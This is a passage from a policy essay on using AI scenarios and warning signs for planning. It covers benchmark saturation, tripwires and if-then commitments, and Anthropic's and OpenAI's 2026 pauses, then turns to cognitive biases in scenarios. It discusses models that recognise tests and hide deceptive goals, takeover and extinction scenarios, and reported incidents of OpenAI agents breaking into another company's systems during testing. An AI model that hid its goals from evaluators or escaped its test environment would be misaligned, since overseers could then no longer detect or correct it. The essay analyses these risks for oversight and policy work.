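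The speed of research and the share of it that AI has automated are different quantities, but a simple model connects them. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take half as long. On that model, and if AI caused all of the acceleration, METR's range corresponds to automation of 23% to 67% of the work. But research could also go twice as fast at a company where AI has fully automated nothing and instead makes everyone twice as productive. A planner who adopted the 50% trigger would therefore be unable to tell now whether it had been met. The Centre for Future Generations uses a better threshold, a threefold speed-up, because METR tried to measure the speed-up, and its central estimate is still below threefold.

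### How measurements fail

Even a well-chosen warning sign stops being useful if the measurement behind it fails. The most common failure is saturation, when the best models score so highly on a test that it can't distinguish between them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models have scored just below 90%. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues recommended FrontierMath as a test that should last much longer, and said the best models were far below expert level on it. OpenAI announced its 98% score on FrontierMath about half a year later. To avoid a gap in the record when it matters most, a planner who relies on one test will need to introduce a replacement before the old test saturates, and use both for a while.

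A score can also depend on the conditions of the test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an AI system learns to solve puzzles in unfamiliar environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that other developers can't use, and 62.7% with the test organisers' neutral software. If a government had chosen a score of 90% as its warning sign without naming the software, officials could now argue either that the score had been reached or that it hadn't. Models may also have seen a test's questions during training. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU 57% of the time.

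Time horizons have a different limit, because a test can measure a horizon only if it contains tasks of about that length. If the longest tasks take people two days and a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon might be three days or three months. Models came to complete nearly all of METR's original tasks, and the November update added much longer ones. METR estimated how long some of these would take people, so part of the uncertainty is now in the human times instead of the models' performance.

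The tests may also favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, as Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real work. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, since AI could speed up research considerably by doing thousands of short tasks. But the time horizon will probably be longer than the tasks companies can delegate, which matters when using it as a warning sign.

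The most diagnostic figures are also the hardest to check. The companies hold the records of who wrote the code, how many experiments AI systems ran and how often they failed, and Sarma and colleagues note that much of the evidence comes from researchers with reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. METR's access to Anthropic was an improvement, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, as well as some of the findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. Outsiders therefore have the estimate but lack much of what they would need to judge whether it will keep rising. Mowshowitz adds that people looking only at public models could argue that progress had hardly accelerated, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only with data on models that the company had not released.

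### Scenarios that give no warning

This problem could get worse. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced programming or research abilities for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected the models to stay internal and a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons for expecting companies to keep models internal were that a release would help competitors and that computing power might be worth more in research than in serving customers. Others thought companies would have to keep selling their best models to satisfy investors. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people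 invited did not take part, but the argument about computing power is plausible regardless.

Two of the four AI Pathways scenarios unfold largely out of sight. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand more and more decisions to AI systems while productivity stays high. Around 2028, life starts to get worse, but hardly anyone understands why. By 2030 the human population is falling sharply, and few people know it. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve itself in 2028, people lose control of the process in 2029, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

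How reassuring it is when a warning sign doesn't appear depends on how likely the sign was to appear in the dangerous case. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model is hiding its goals, and testers wrongly flag 5% of honest models as deceptive. If the tests catch 80% of deceptive models, a clean result lowers the 30% to about 8%. If they catch only 20%, it lowers it to about 27%. If a deceptive model can recognise tests and behave well in them, so that testers flag it no more often than an honest one, a clean result leaves the chance at 30%, the same as if nobody had run the tests.

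People who expect a warning sign learn a lot from its absence, provided that somebody was looking for it. This explains why, in the Forecasting Research Institute's work with worried and sceptical forecasters, the worried group said it would be less worried if years passed without certain dangerous capabilities becoming apparent. But in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where available tests can't reveal Agent-4's goals, the absence of warning signs would be misleading. Testers can get some idea of how informative an absence is by trying their methods on models that researchers have secretly trained to deceive, though a more capable model may be better at hiding than any of those.

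A scenario writer who finds no outward sign before a branch point can look for traces that secrecy would leave. A company that keeps its best model for research may release less, hire researchers more slowly, or use more electricity than its sales explain. None of these is strong evidence alone, and a company could disguise some of them. The writer can also respond to the missing sign by proposing a lever that would expose the hidden activity, such as laws that protect whistleblowers or regular access for auditors to a company's research.

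Where neither works, the last visible event may come long before the danger. In "Crash on Takeoff", cautious developers openly build the first artificial general intelligence in 2026, two years before another company starts its secret project. Anyone preparing for that scenario would have to act on the 2026 announcement, when the only such AI appears to be under control.

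## Tying warning signs to reactions

Even a clear warning sign helps only if someone has the authority to act on it, a prepared response, and enough time to carry it out. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee has the authority but neither a prepared response nor enough time.

Officials can test their readiness by imagining that a warning sign appears today. Mengesha and colleagues suggest doing this for an unreleased model that copies itself to rented servers. Officials would ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, whom that agency would have to consult, and which laws would let it demand access to the servers or order a shutdown. If they can't answer, they need to settle these questions before any sign appears.

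### Lead time

Suppose a warning sign appears in month 3, and a reaction takes eight months and is useful only if finished by month 9. The sign's lead time is six months. An official who starts when the sign appears will finish in month 11, two months too late. To finish by month 9, the official would have to start in month 1, two months before the sign appears.

The official could look for an earlier sign or a quicker reaction, or do some of the work in advance. Suppose the first three months of work go to drafting a legal order, hiring engineers and agreeing on procedures with the companies that rent out servers. If the official has finished these tasks when the sign appears in month 3, only five months of work remain, and the reaction is ready in month 8.

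Ordinary delays can easily use up the spare month. If a company takes a month to report the test result and ministers take another month to decide what to do, the reaction is not ready until month 10. A legal duty to report quickly would shorten the first delay. Ministers could remove the second by deciding in advance how to react to the sign, which is the main attraction of a tripwire.

### How likely the scenario has to be

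The official also has to decide how probable the scenario must be to justify the expense. Let *p* be the probability of the scenario, *L* the loss if it happens and nobody reacts, *C* the cost of reacting, and *f* the share of the loss that the reaction averts. Without a reaction, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the official pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose (1 − *f*)*pL*. Reacting is therefore better when

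C + (1 − f)pL < pL, which means p > C ÷ (f × L).

If the reaction costs £2 billion and averts half of a £20 billion loss, the threshold is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If it comes so late that it averts only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 100%, so even if the disaster were certain, the official would only break even by reacting.

This rule compares reacting now with never reacting. The official can often also prepare and then wait for the sign. Suppose preparation accounts for £0.2 billion of the £2 billion, and the sign has an 80% chance of appearing by month 3 if the scenario is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The table shows the average gain over doing nothing, in billions of pounds.

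| Probability of the scenario before the sign | React at once | Prepare, and finish only if the sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| 10% | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 3.6 |

With these figures, neither option is worth the money if the probability is below about 8%. Between 8% and 47%, preparing and waiting is best, even though reacting at once would pass the 20% test for much of that range. Above 47%, the official should react immediately, because the scenario would still be likely enough to justify reacting even if the sign failed to appear.

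Nobody can estimate the loss from an AI disaster precisely, so the exact boundaries matter less than the width of the middle range. Cheap preparation is worthwhile for many people, even if they disagree about the danger. But the official can wait only if the sign comes early enough, and in a scenario with no warning has to fall back on the simple rule.

### False alarms

An official who follows this advice will often react to false alarms. If the scenario has a 10% probability, it occurs in 100 of 1,000 imagined futures, and the sign appears in 80 of those. The sign also appears in 180 of the other 900, so about seven in ten alarms are false. With a threshold of 20%, an official should tolerate up to four false alarms for every real one, so finishing the work is still the right decision each time.

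Few governments could keep that up. After several false alarms, ministers may release the money late and companies may comply slowly. If the reaction then averts a quarter of the loss instead of half, the threshold rises from 20% to 40%. The sign still raises the probability from 10% to about 31%, but that no longer reaches the threshold, so officials would be right to ignore it even though the danger hasn't changed.

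A successful reaction can also look like a false alarm. If OpenBrain's committee suspended Agent-4 and no disaster followed, critics could say there had never been any danger. The committee would need to keep the evidence that led to its decision and let outsiders examine it afterwards.

Planners can limit the damage from false alarms by announcing in advance how many they expect, and by choosing a first reaction that takes little effort and is easy to reverse. OpenAI faced a small version of this problem with the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that these may mistake legitimate work for misuse, even when the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be asked to review a flagged action, which takes a moment. For customers who connect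 their own software to the model, the task stops, so each mistake disrupts their work more and gives them a stronger reason to complain about the safeguard.

### The case for tripwires

An if-then commitment ties a tripwire to a reaction. The developer promises that if an AI model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will either have certain protections in place or delay the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

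The danger in his example is a model that can replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire is the ability to give someone a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. This imagined person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not release or keep the model.

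Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed this line, because that would require releasing real weapons. Researchers can approximate the test by asking volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. Most developers instead give the model easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these probably can't do the harder work, but developers learn much less if it passes. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with the protections becoming compulsory when tests show that a model is getting close to the line.

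People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on commitments like this, because someone who thinks the danger is remote expects to pay for little more than the tests. A company also knows from them what to build and by when. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such commitments settle who acts and how without requiring anyone to predict the date. The decision is then made before a competitor is two months behind and billions of dollars depend on the answer.

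Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to restrain companies for long when large profits are at stake, and he wants regulation to replace them. He also thinks such promises suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. The decline in "Accelerando, Diminuendo", where people gradually hand over decisions to AI, has no obvious point for a tripwire. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve a tripwire.

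### The case against

Sarma and colleagues advise caution about tripwires. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations, reached the top of tests designed to last for years and gained users extremely quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

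The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks because no government had promised to act if AI passed a bar exam. The lack of a response shows only that a milestone has little effect when nobody has committed in advance to reacting to it, and supporters of tripwires would agree with that.

The other objections are more serious. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people writing such commitments in 2020 would have called for a pause once AI appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done or nearly done such things, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. That is a good reason to suspect that people lower their standards as the technology advances. But people in 2020 might also have chosen the wrong threshold for a pause because they had never seen such a model.

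Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided that it had made this kind of mistake. Its first policy required stronger protections for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify those protections. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint at which it would test the model further and speed up work on safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the change. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company that moves a threshold has learned something or merely wants to avoid adding the protections.

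Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers publish different thresholds and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm a crossing. They want governments to be able to verify and enforce the developers' promises. A developer that judges its own models has an incentive not to declare a crossing that would cost it money.

### Reassessment triggers

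A reassessment trigger requires somebody to review a plan but leaves the result open. This avoids committing anyone to a reaction that turns out to be wrong, though the reviewers can always decide to do nothing. The trigger is more useful if it names the reviewers, sets a deadline and specifies what happens if they can't agree. For example, a company could keep a new model off its research systems until the review is finished, so that delaying the review would no longer help whoever wants to carry on with the plan.

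Sarma and colleagues match the type of trigger to the type of policy:

| Policy | What should prompt a change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | A demonstrated capability | A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a danger before anyone sells it |
| Research, training and computing infrastructure | Nothing; support should be continuous | Research programmes and skilled workers take years to develop |
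| Jobs, welfare and retraining | Measured effects on employment, wages and productivity | Officials can see what is happening and adjust their response |

The first row means governments need access to models before release, and people who can test them. Sarma and colleagues would plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they think being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building test centres too early.

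Governments face the lead-time problem again in the third row, even though it seems to allow them to wait. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that it takes years to fund better unemployment insurance, expand retraining and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. In a future like Transformation Economy, a government that began drafting laws only when unemployment rose would help few of the first people affected. It could instead pass the law early and tie the start of payments to the unemployment figures.

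### Adaptive pathways in Dutch water management

Mengesha and colleagues mention Dutch flood protection as a field that already monitors conditions and adapts to them. Dutch planners use a method called adaptive pathways, which sets out a sequence of measures instead of one final plan. They draw the measures like a metro map, where each line is a measure, such as raising a dike, and ends where that measure would no longer protect people well enough. The stations show where planners can switch to another measure.

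The method distinguishes signals, which show that conditions are changing and that planners should prepare, from triggers, which are the points at which planners start the next measure. Planners set each trigger early enough to finish that measure before the current one fails.

Suppose a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, work has to start at 40 centimetres. If the rise speeds up to two centimetres a year, work has to start at 20. Planners who watched only the water level would still start at 40 and finish ten years late. Planners therefore also need to watch the speed of the rise and anything likely to change it, such as melting ice in Antarctica.

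The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a government needs a year to prepare for systems that can complete four weeks of software work on their own. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, the government has to start preparing when the horizon reaches about six working days. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as recent reports suggest, the government has to start at two working days. The longest reported horizons are already about one working week, so the government still has a little time at the slower pace but should have started months ago at the faster one.

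The metro map also shows which choices rule out later ones. A government can lift a limit on the computing power used for research, but a company that lets anyone download a model can't get the copies back. It makes sense to require stronger evidence before taking an irreversible step.

Dutch planners have advantages that AI planners lack. Public bodies measure the sea level, it usually rises slowly, and setting a trigger doesn't affect it. An AI company can change its tests, keep a model secret or redefine the threshold.

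### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Events in 2026 provided some evidence about which kinds of commitment survive. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models became too dangerous. The promise had some effect. In May 2025, the company introduced stricter protections, called ASL-3, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better filters, and that it has applied such protections as a precaution when unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

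On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge in anticipation of thresholds that it expected to be unable to handle. No incident prompted the change, and the company had not announced that a model had crossed the next threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, and more powerful models became available before the studies ended. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the protections for later levels alone, and the American government showed little interest in imposing them on everyone. Setting a threshold in advance therefore did influence Anthropic, but it led the company to withdraw the commitment before it fell due.

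Anthropic's main argument is that a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful competitors. If a pause costs £2 billion and the loss would be £20 billion, but competitors carry on and the pause averts only 5% of the loss, the action threshold is 200%, so no probability is high enough to justify pausing. However, Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and could have moved others to act. If it persuaded governments to restrain every developer, it might avert far more than 5% of the loss.

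Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. The old policy also had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the update, concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

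Karnofsky, who had made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on the new policy, which keeps a narrower conditional promise. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all the competitors close to building such a model have strong protections, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match their safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

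The promise depends on recognising a highly capable model. One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, with two years' progress made in one, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. If computing power and better methods together normally improve AI ninefold in a year, the test requires an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in that time. Anthropic changed the definition in April and again in July, when it decided that steady progress would not meet the test, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

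METR's estimate of the recent acceleration ranges from well below a doubling to well above it. METR and Anthropic use different baselines, but the comparison supports Sarma and colleagues' warning about thresholds.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI had its own set of thresholds, called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company expanded its tests, allowed internal work with the model only under stricter security requirements, and slowed the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown.

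This is the clearest case in 2026 of a tripwire that worked. It had a buffer, since OpenAI reacted before it was sure the model met the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it did. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections and restricted access to its most powerful cyber tools. *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model OpenAI has broadly deployed.

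A model that reaches the highest danger level can still be released. Under the framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards reduced its risk to "medium", and continue developing it only if they reduced the risk to "high". In 2026, OpenAI said that the Critical level required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The threshold determined when OpenAI had to act, but the company still judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Events also reinforced the tripwire, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test a few weeks before the finding.

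### Pauses after the summer's incidents

In response to that break-in, OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role and began to isolate its test environments better, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's tighter approach to both the incident and the evidence that Astra might be Critical, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The Associated Press reported that further incidents led OpenAI to pause training of its latest models in September. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

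The September pause was mainly a response to unplanned events. Incidents are more convincing than test results, because it is hard to argue that a model can't break into a company after it has done so. But relying on incidents means waiting until something has gone wrong, and the first one may be too serious to recover from. A company could include incidents in its if-then commitments. For instance, it could promise to stop a training run whenever a model gets out of its test environment, and to let outside investigators decide when the run may resume. A scenario writer can describe small incidents that might come before a large one and ask who would have to stop what in response.

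Anthropic provided a different case on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and protect its models better against theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident caused the delay. He didn't cite a capability threshold either, although the summer's incidents had made a pause easier to defend.

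Anthropic gave up its pause pledge in February, then paused anyway nine months later. This suggests that a company can slow down without a formal commitment, but it doesn't show much about what Anthropic would do under more pressure. The delay may also have cost less than companies feared. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and Amodei described the delays as costly.

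Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models. This fixed rule is a small tripwire with a clear trigger. It creates lead time at the point where a scenario like *AI 2027* speeds up, but two weeks help only if the company's tests can find a problem in that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which would remove much of the company's reason for abandoning its pledge.

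Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* quotes Amodei as saying that the company will evaluate its progress in January and extend the six-week delay if it is not satisfied. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a broader policy on the speed of development is due the same month. Outsiders could judge the January decision much better if Anthropic published beforehand what progress it expects and let its outside evaluators report whether it had made that progress.

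## How scenarios mislead writers and readers, and change events

A scenario can be believable at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has about a 35% chance (0.9^10). At 80% per step, the chance falls to about 11%. Each step would need to be about 93% likely for the whole story to have a 50% chance.

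The conjunction problem is that adding claims to a story can't make it more likely, yet often makes it more convincing to readers. It can't become more likely because the probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* suggests counting the details that your favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

Critics can misuse the arithmetic too. They have to ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and a step may be much more likely then than it looks on its own. For example, the White House is far more likely to take an interest once OpenBrain has automated its research. The product also gives the chance of only one route to an outcome. If a ten-step story ends with people losing control of AI, other stories end there as well, so the chance of that ending may be well above 11%.

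### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

The best-known experiment on this error concerns an imaginary woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. When the researchers asked another group which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still rated the combination as more likely.

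The detail that Linda is a feminist makes the statement fit her description better, but in a scenario the added detail is more often a cause. To test the effect of causes, the researchers asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of the students, 58% wrongly chose the second. In another version, the man over 55 was a different person from the survey, which removed the link between age and heart attack without changing how common either was. The share of wrong answers fell to 29%.

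They then tried short scenarios. One group estimated the chance of an outcome alone, and another estimated the chance of the same kind of outcome together with a possible cause. The students answered questions about events in 1983 in April 1982, and the forecasters did so that July.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
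| 115 people at a forecasting conference | America and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and America and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.47% |
| The same conference | American oil consumption drops by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American oil consumption drops by 30%: 0.36% |

Most people at the conference were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Their average estimate was still more than three times as high when the story included an invasion.

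Mentioning the invasion may have given people useful information. Those who read only about the suspension may not have thought of a reason for it, so perhaps they guessed too low and the others were about right. This is a fair reading of the table, although it can't explain the answers about Linda, where each student saw both statements. It also suggests that writers should list several ways an outcome could come about, not only the one in the story, before estimating how likely it is.

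Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than to judge how likely both are. The first probability is higher, and thinking about it raises their estimate of the second. A reader of *AI 2027* who is certain that America would speed up if China stole the model may also become more confident that China will steal it.

### The simulation heuristic

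When people can't calculate a probability, they may judge it by how easily they can imagine events leading to the outcome. Kahneman and Tversky call this the simulation heuristic. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) describes two travellers who share a car, get stuck in traffic and reach the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time. Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Both men expected to miss their flights and both did, but it is easier to imagine Mr Tees catching his, and 96% of the students asked thought he would be more upset.

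Another of their experiments is directly relevant to the search for levers. Students read about a Mr Jones, who dies on his way home from work when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version Mr Jones has taken an unusual route, and in the other he has left the office early. The students then completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might.

| What the student changed first | Unusual route (62 students) | Early departure (61 students) |
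|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left | 2 | 16 |

The remaining students mostly had him drive through the amber light instead of stopping, or removed the teenager. Nobody suggested that Mr Jones might have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, which would also have saved him. People tend to undo whatever was out of the ordinary and leave normal conditions and quantities alone. They also tend to change something about the person they are focusing on. In a version with more detail about the teenager, 68% of the students who spoke for his family removed him from the scene, compared with 28% of those who spoke for the Jones family.

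A reader who looks for levers in *AI 2027* by asking "if only" will probably find the committee's decision about Agent-4, which is dramatic and involves the main characters. They may well miss how much computing power companies devote to research, an ordinary quantity that grows in the background. Working backwards from each branch point through everything it requires helps correct this.

Kahneman and Tversky observed informally that a story's plausibility seems to depend much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. If so, a writer who repairs the step that critics find hardest to believe may make the story far more convincing while barely changing its probability. Kahneman and Tversky also hypothesised that people favour stories that depend on dramatic events and underestimate slow changes. They said that research was lacking, but the hypothesis is a good reason to include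 a future like "Accelerando, Diminuendo", where people hand over control a little at a time.

Scenarios mislead most when they describe plans, because each step is plausible but the plan can fail in many ways that each seem too unlikely to write down. If any of 50 independent mishaps could wreck a plan, and each has a 2% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 64%. The writer of a normative scenario has to estimate the chance of failure separately, as the AI Futures Project did for the deal between America and China in its scenario.

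### Experiments with whole scenario exercises

Consultants recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, arguing that business people who imagine a wider range of futures will see why they might be wrong (Econlib, 2006). The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had political experts imagine different ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop, and compared the probabilities they gave before and after.

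After the scenario exercise, the experts gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Tetlock found that this error was largest among experts who liked to weigh many points of view, because they could find something plausible in every story. These experts were otherwise better forecasters than colleagues with one big theory.

Scaling the numbers back to 100% doesn't fully correct the distortion. Suppose someone gives slow, steady and explosive AI progress chances of 25%, 60% and 15%, then writes a story about each and revises the figures to 45%, 55% and 40%, which add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 gives about 32%, 39% and 29%. The probability of explosive progress has almost doubled, though the writer has learned only that all three stories can be told.

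Other experiments have found benefits. Meissner and Wulf (2013) had management students work on a business decision and found that scenario planning improved the quality of their decisions and made them less prone to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains instead of losses. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with practitioners judging long-range investments. The practitioners judged an investment more favorably after seeing a scenario in which it did well and less favorably after one in which it did badly. Those who considered several scenarios also came to prefer more flexible investments.

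These results are compatible with Tetlock's, because he tested whether scenarios improve estimates of probability and the others tested how they affect decisions. An exercise could worsen people's estimates but improve their decisions, since someone who overestimates the probability of several futures may still sensibly choose an option that works in most of them. But the investment experiments also show how strongly the choice of scenario can influence readers. An official who reads only *AI 2027* will probably value protection against theft more highly than one who reads only Open Frontier, even if both started with the same opinion.

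None of these experiments concerned AI, and a classroom decision is much simpler than a national policy. Still, they support using scenarios to find options and weaknesses, and estimating probabilities separately, preferably writing them down before anyone drafts a story. The list of outcomes should include "none of these", and anyone who later raises one probability should say which others they are lowering to compensate.

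### A family of futures

Defenders of scenarios accept that a detailed story is very unlikely to come true exactly, but they don't think this matters much. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo agrees that the chance of events happening exactly as in *AI 2027* is extremely small. He regards the story as one path through a branching tree and expects what actually happens to resemble it in many ways. On this view, a scenario represents many similar futures, and a lever has to depend only on what those futures have in common.

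Protecting AI models against theft matters if a company has a model worth stealing, a foreign state tries to steal it, and ordinary defences would fail. The year, the company's name and Agent-4's hidden goals are irrelevant. A reader might put the chance of all three conditions at 60% while giving the full story far less than 1%, and the case for protection depends on the 60%.

Other levers help only if more of the scenario comes true. A procedure for suspending a model like Agent-4, for example, helps only if the company notices something odd, the news reaches officials, they have the power to act and are willing to use it, and suspending the model still works. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance given the ones before, the procedure would be useful in about a third of futures. That may be enough to justify something that takes so little effort to prepare, but the writer should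 calculate the probability.

The defence fails when a lever depends on timing. Verification equipment that takes two years to build is useless in a future where leaders want a pause in six months, even if it would work in a similar future with a later pause. The defence also fails if the lever has opposite effects within the family. Strict secrecy protects a model from foreign spies, but in a future where the company is the danger, the same secrecy keeps out auditors and journalists. And if every future in the family shares a doubtful premise, such as a large speed-up from automated research, having many futures offers no protection.

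Defenders of a scenario can also widen its family of similar futures after the fact, so that almost any future counts. To prevent this, the writer can say at the start which links the advice depends on and what would break them. Critics can then challenge those links instead of incidental details such as the president's name.

### The costs that the AI Futures Project concedes

The AI Futures Project recommends testing policies with scenarios but acknowledges several drawbacks. One is that people get stuck on specifics. A writer can't easily put "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a story, so a guess and a near-certainty look the same on the page. Readers also can't tell which details matter to the outcome, and they may spend their time arguing about ones that don't. The footnotes and supplements to *AI 2027* help careful readers, but not people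 who hear about the scenario from a friend or a headline, which is how a scenario that succeeds with the public will reach many people.

A long scenario also takes an official an hour or more to read, while a principle can be taken in at a glance. The project addresses this by attaching a short list of the main ideas. It also argues that the story may be worth the time because it is more engaging and easier to understand. That is probably true, but the experiments above show that an engaging story can also persuade for bad reasons. Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it flow, which could have made the scenario seem more likely without changing its actual probability.

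Writing concretely may also make a writer more confident while they are still confused about the parts the story leaves out. The project calls this illusory confidence and considers some of it unavoidable. It suggests asking outside reviewers to find the gaps, and argues that writing a scenario still removes more confusion than an abstract argument does. It offers no measurements to support that claim, which remains the judgement of people who like the method. A team could check for illusory confidence by asking its members for probabilities before and after drafting, and for the evidence behind each change. It could then treat a change as suspect if the draft is the only new evidence.

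The project considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk. Someone who has spent months on one future can imagine it much more easily than others, and may design policies that work only in that future. Writing many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points, and favouring policies that do well across them, can counter this. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* that readers who have a real tree of scenarios won't have the same illusion of certainty. But when Tetlock's experts imagined more futures, they became less attached to one story and overestimated the likelihood of the others. More scenarios help with testing levers, as long as nobody treats the number of scenarios in which something happens as its probability.

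### How a published scenario can change events

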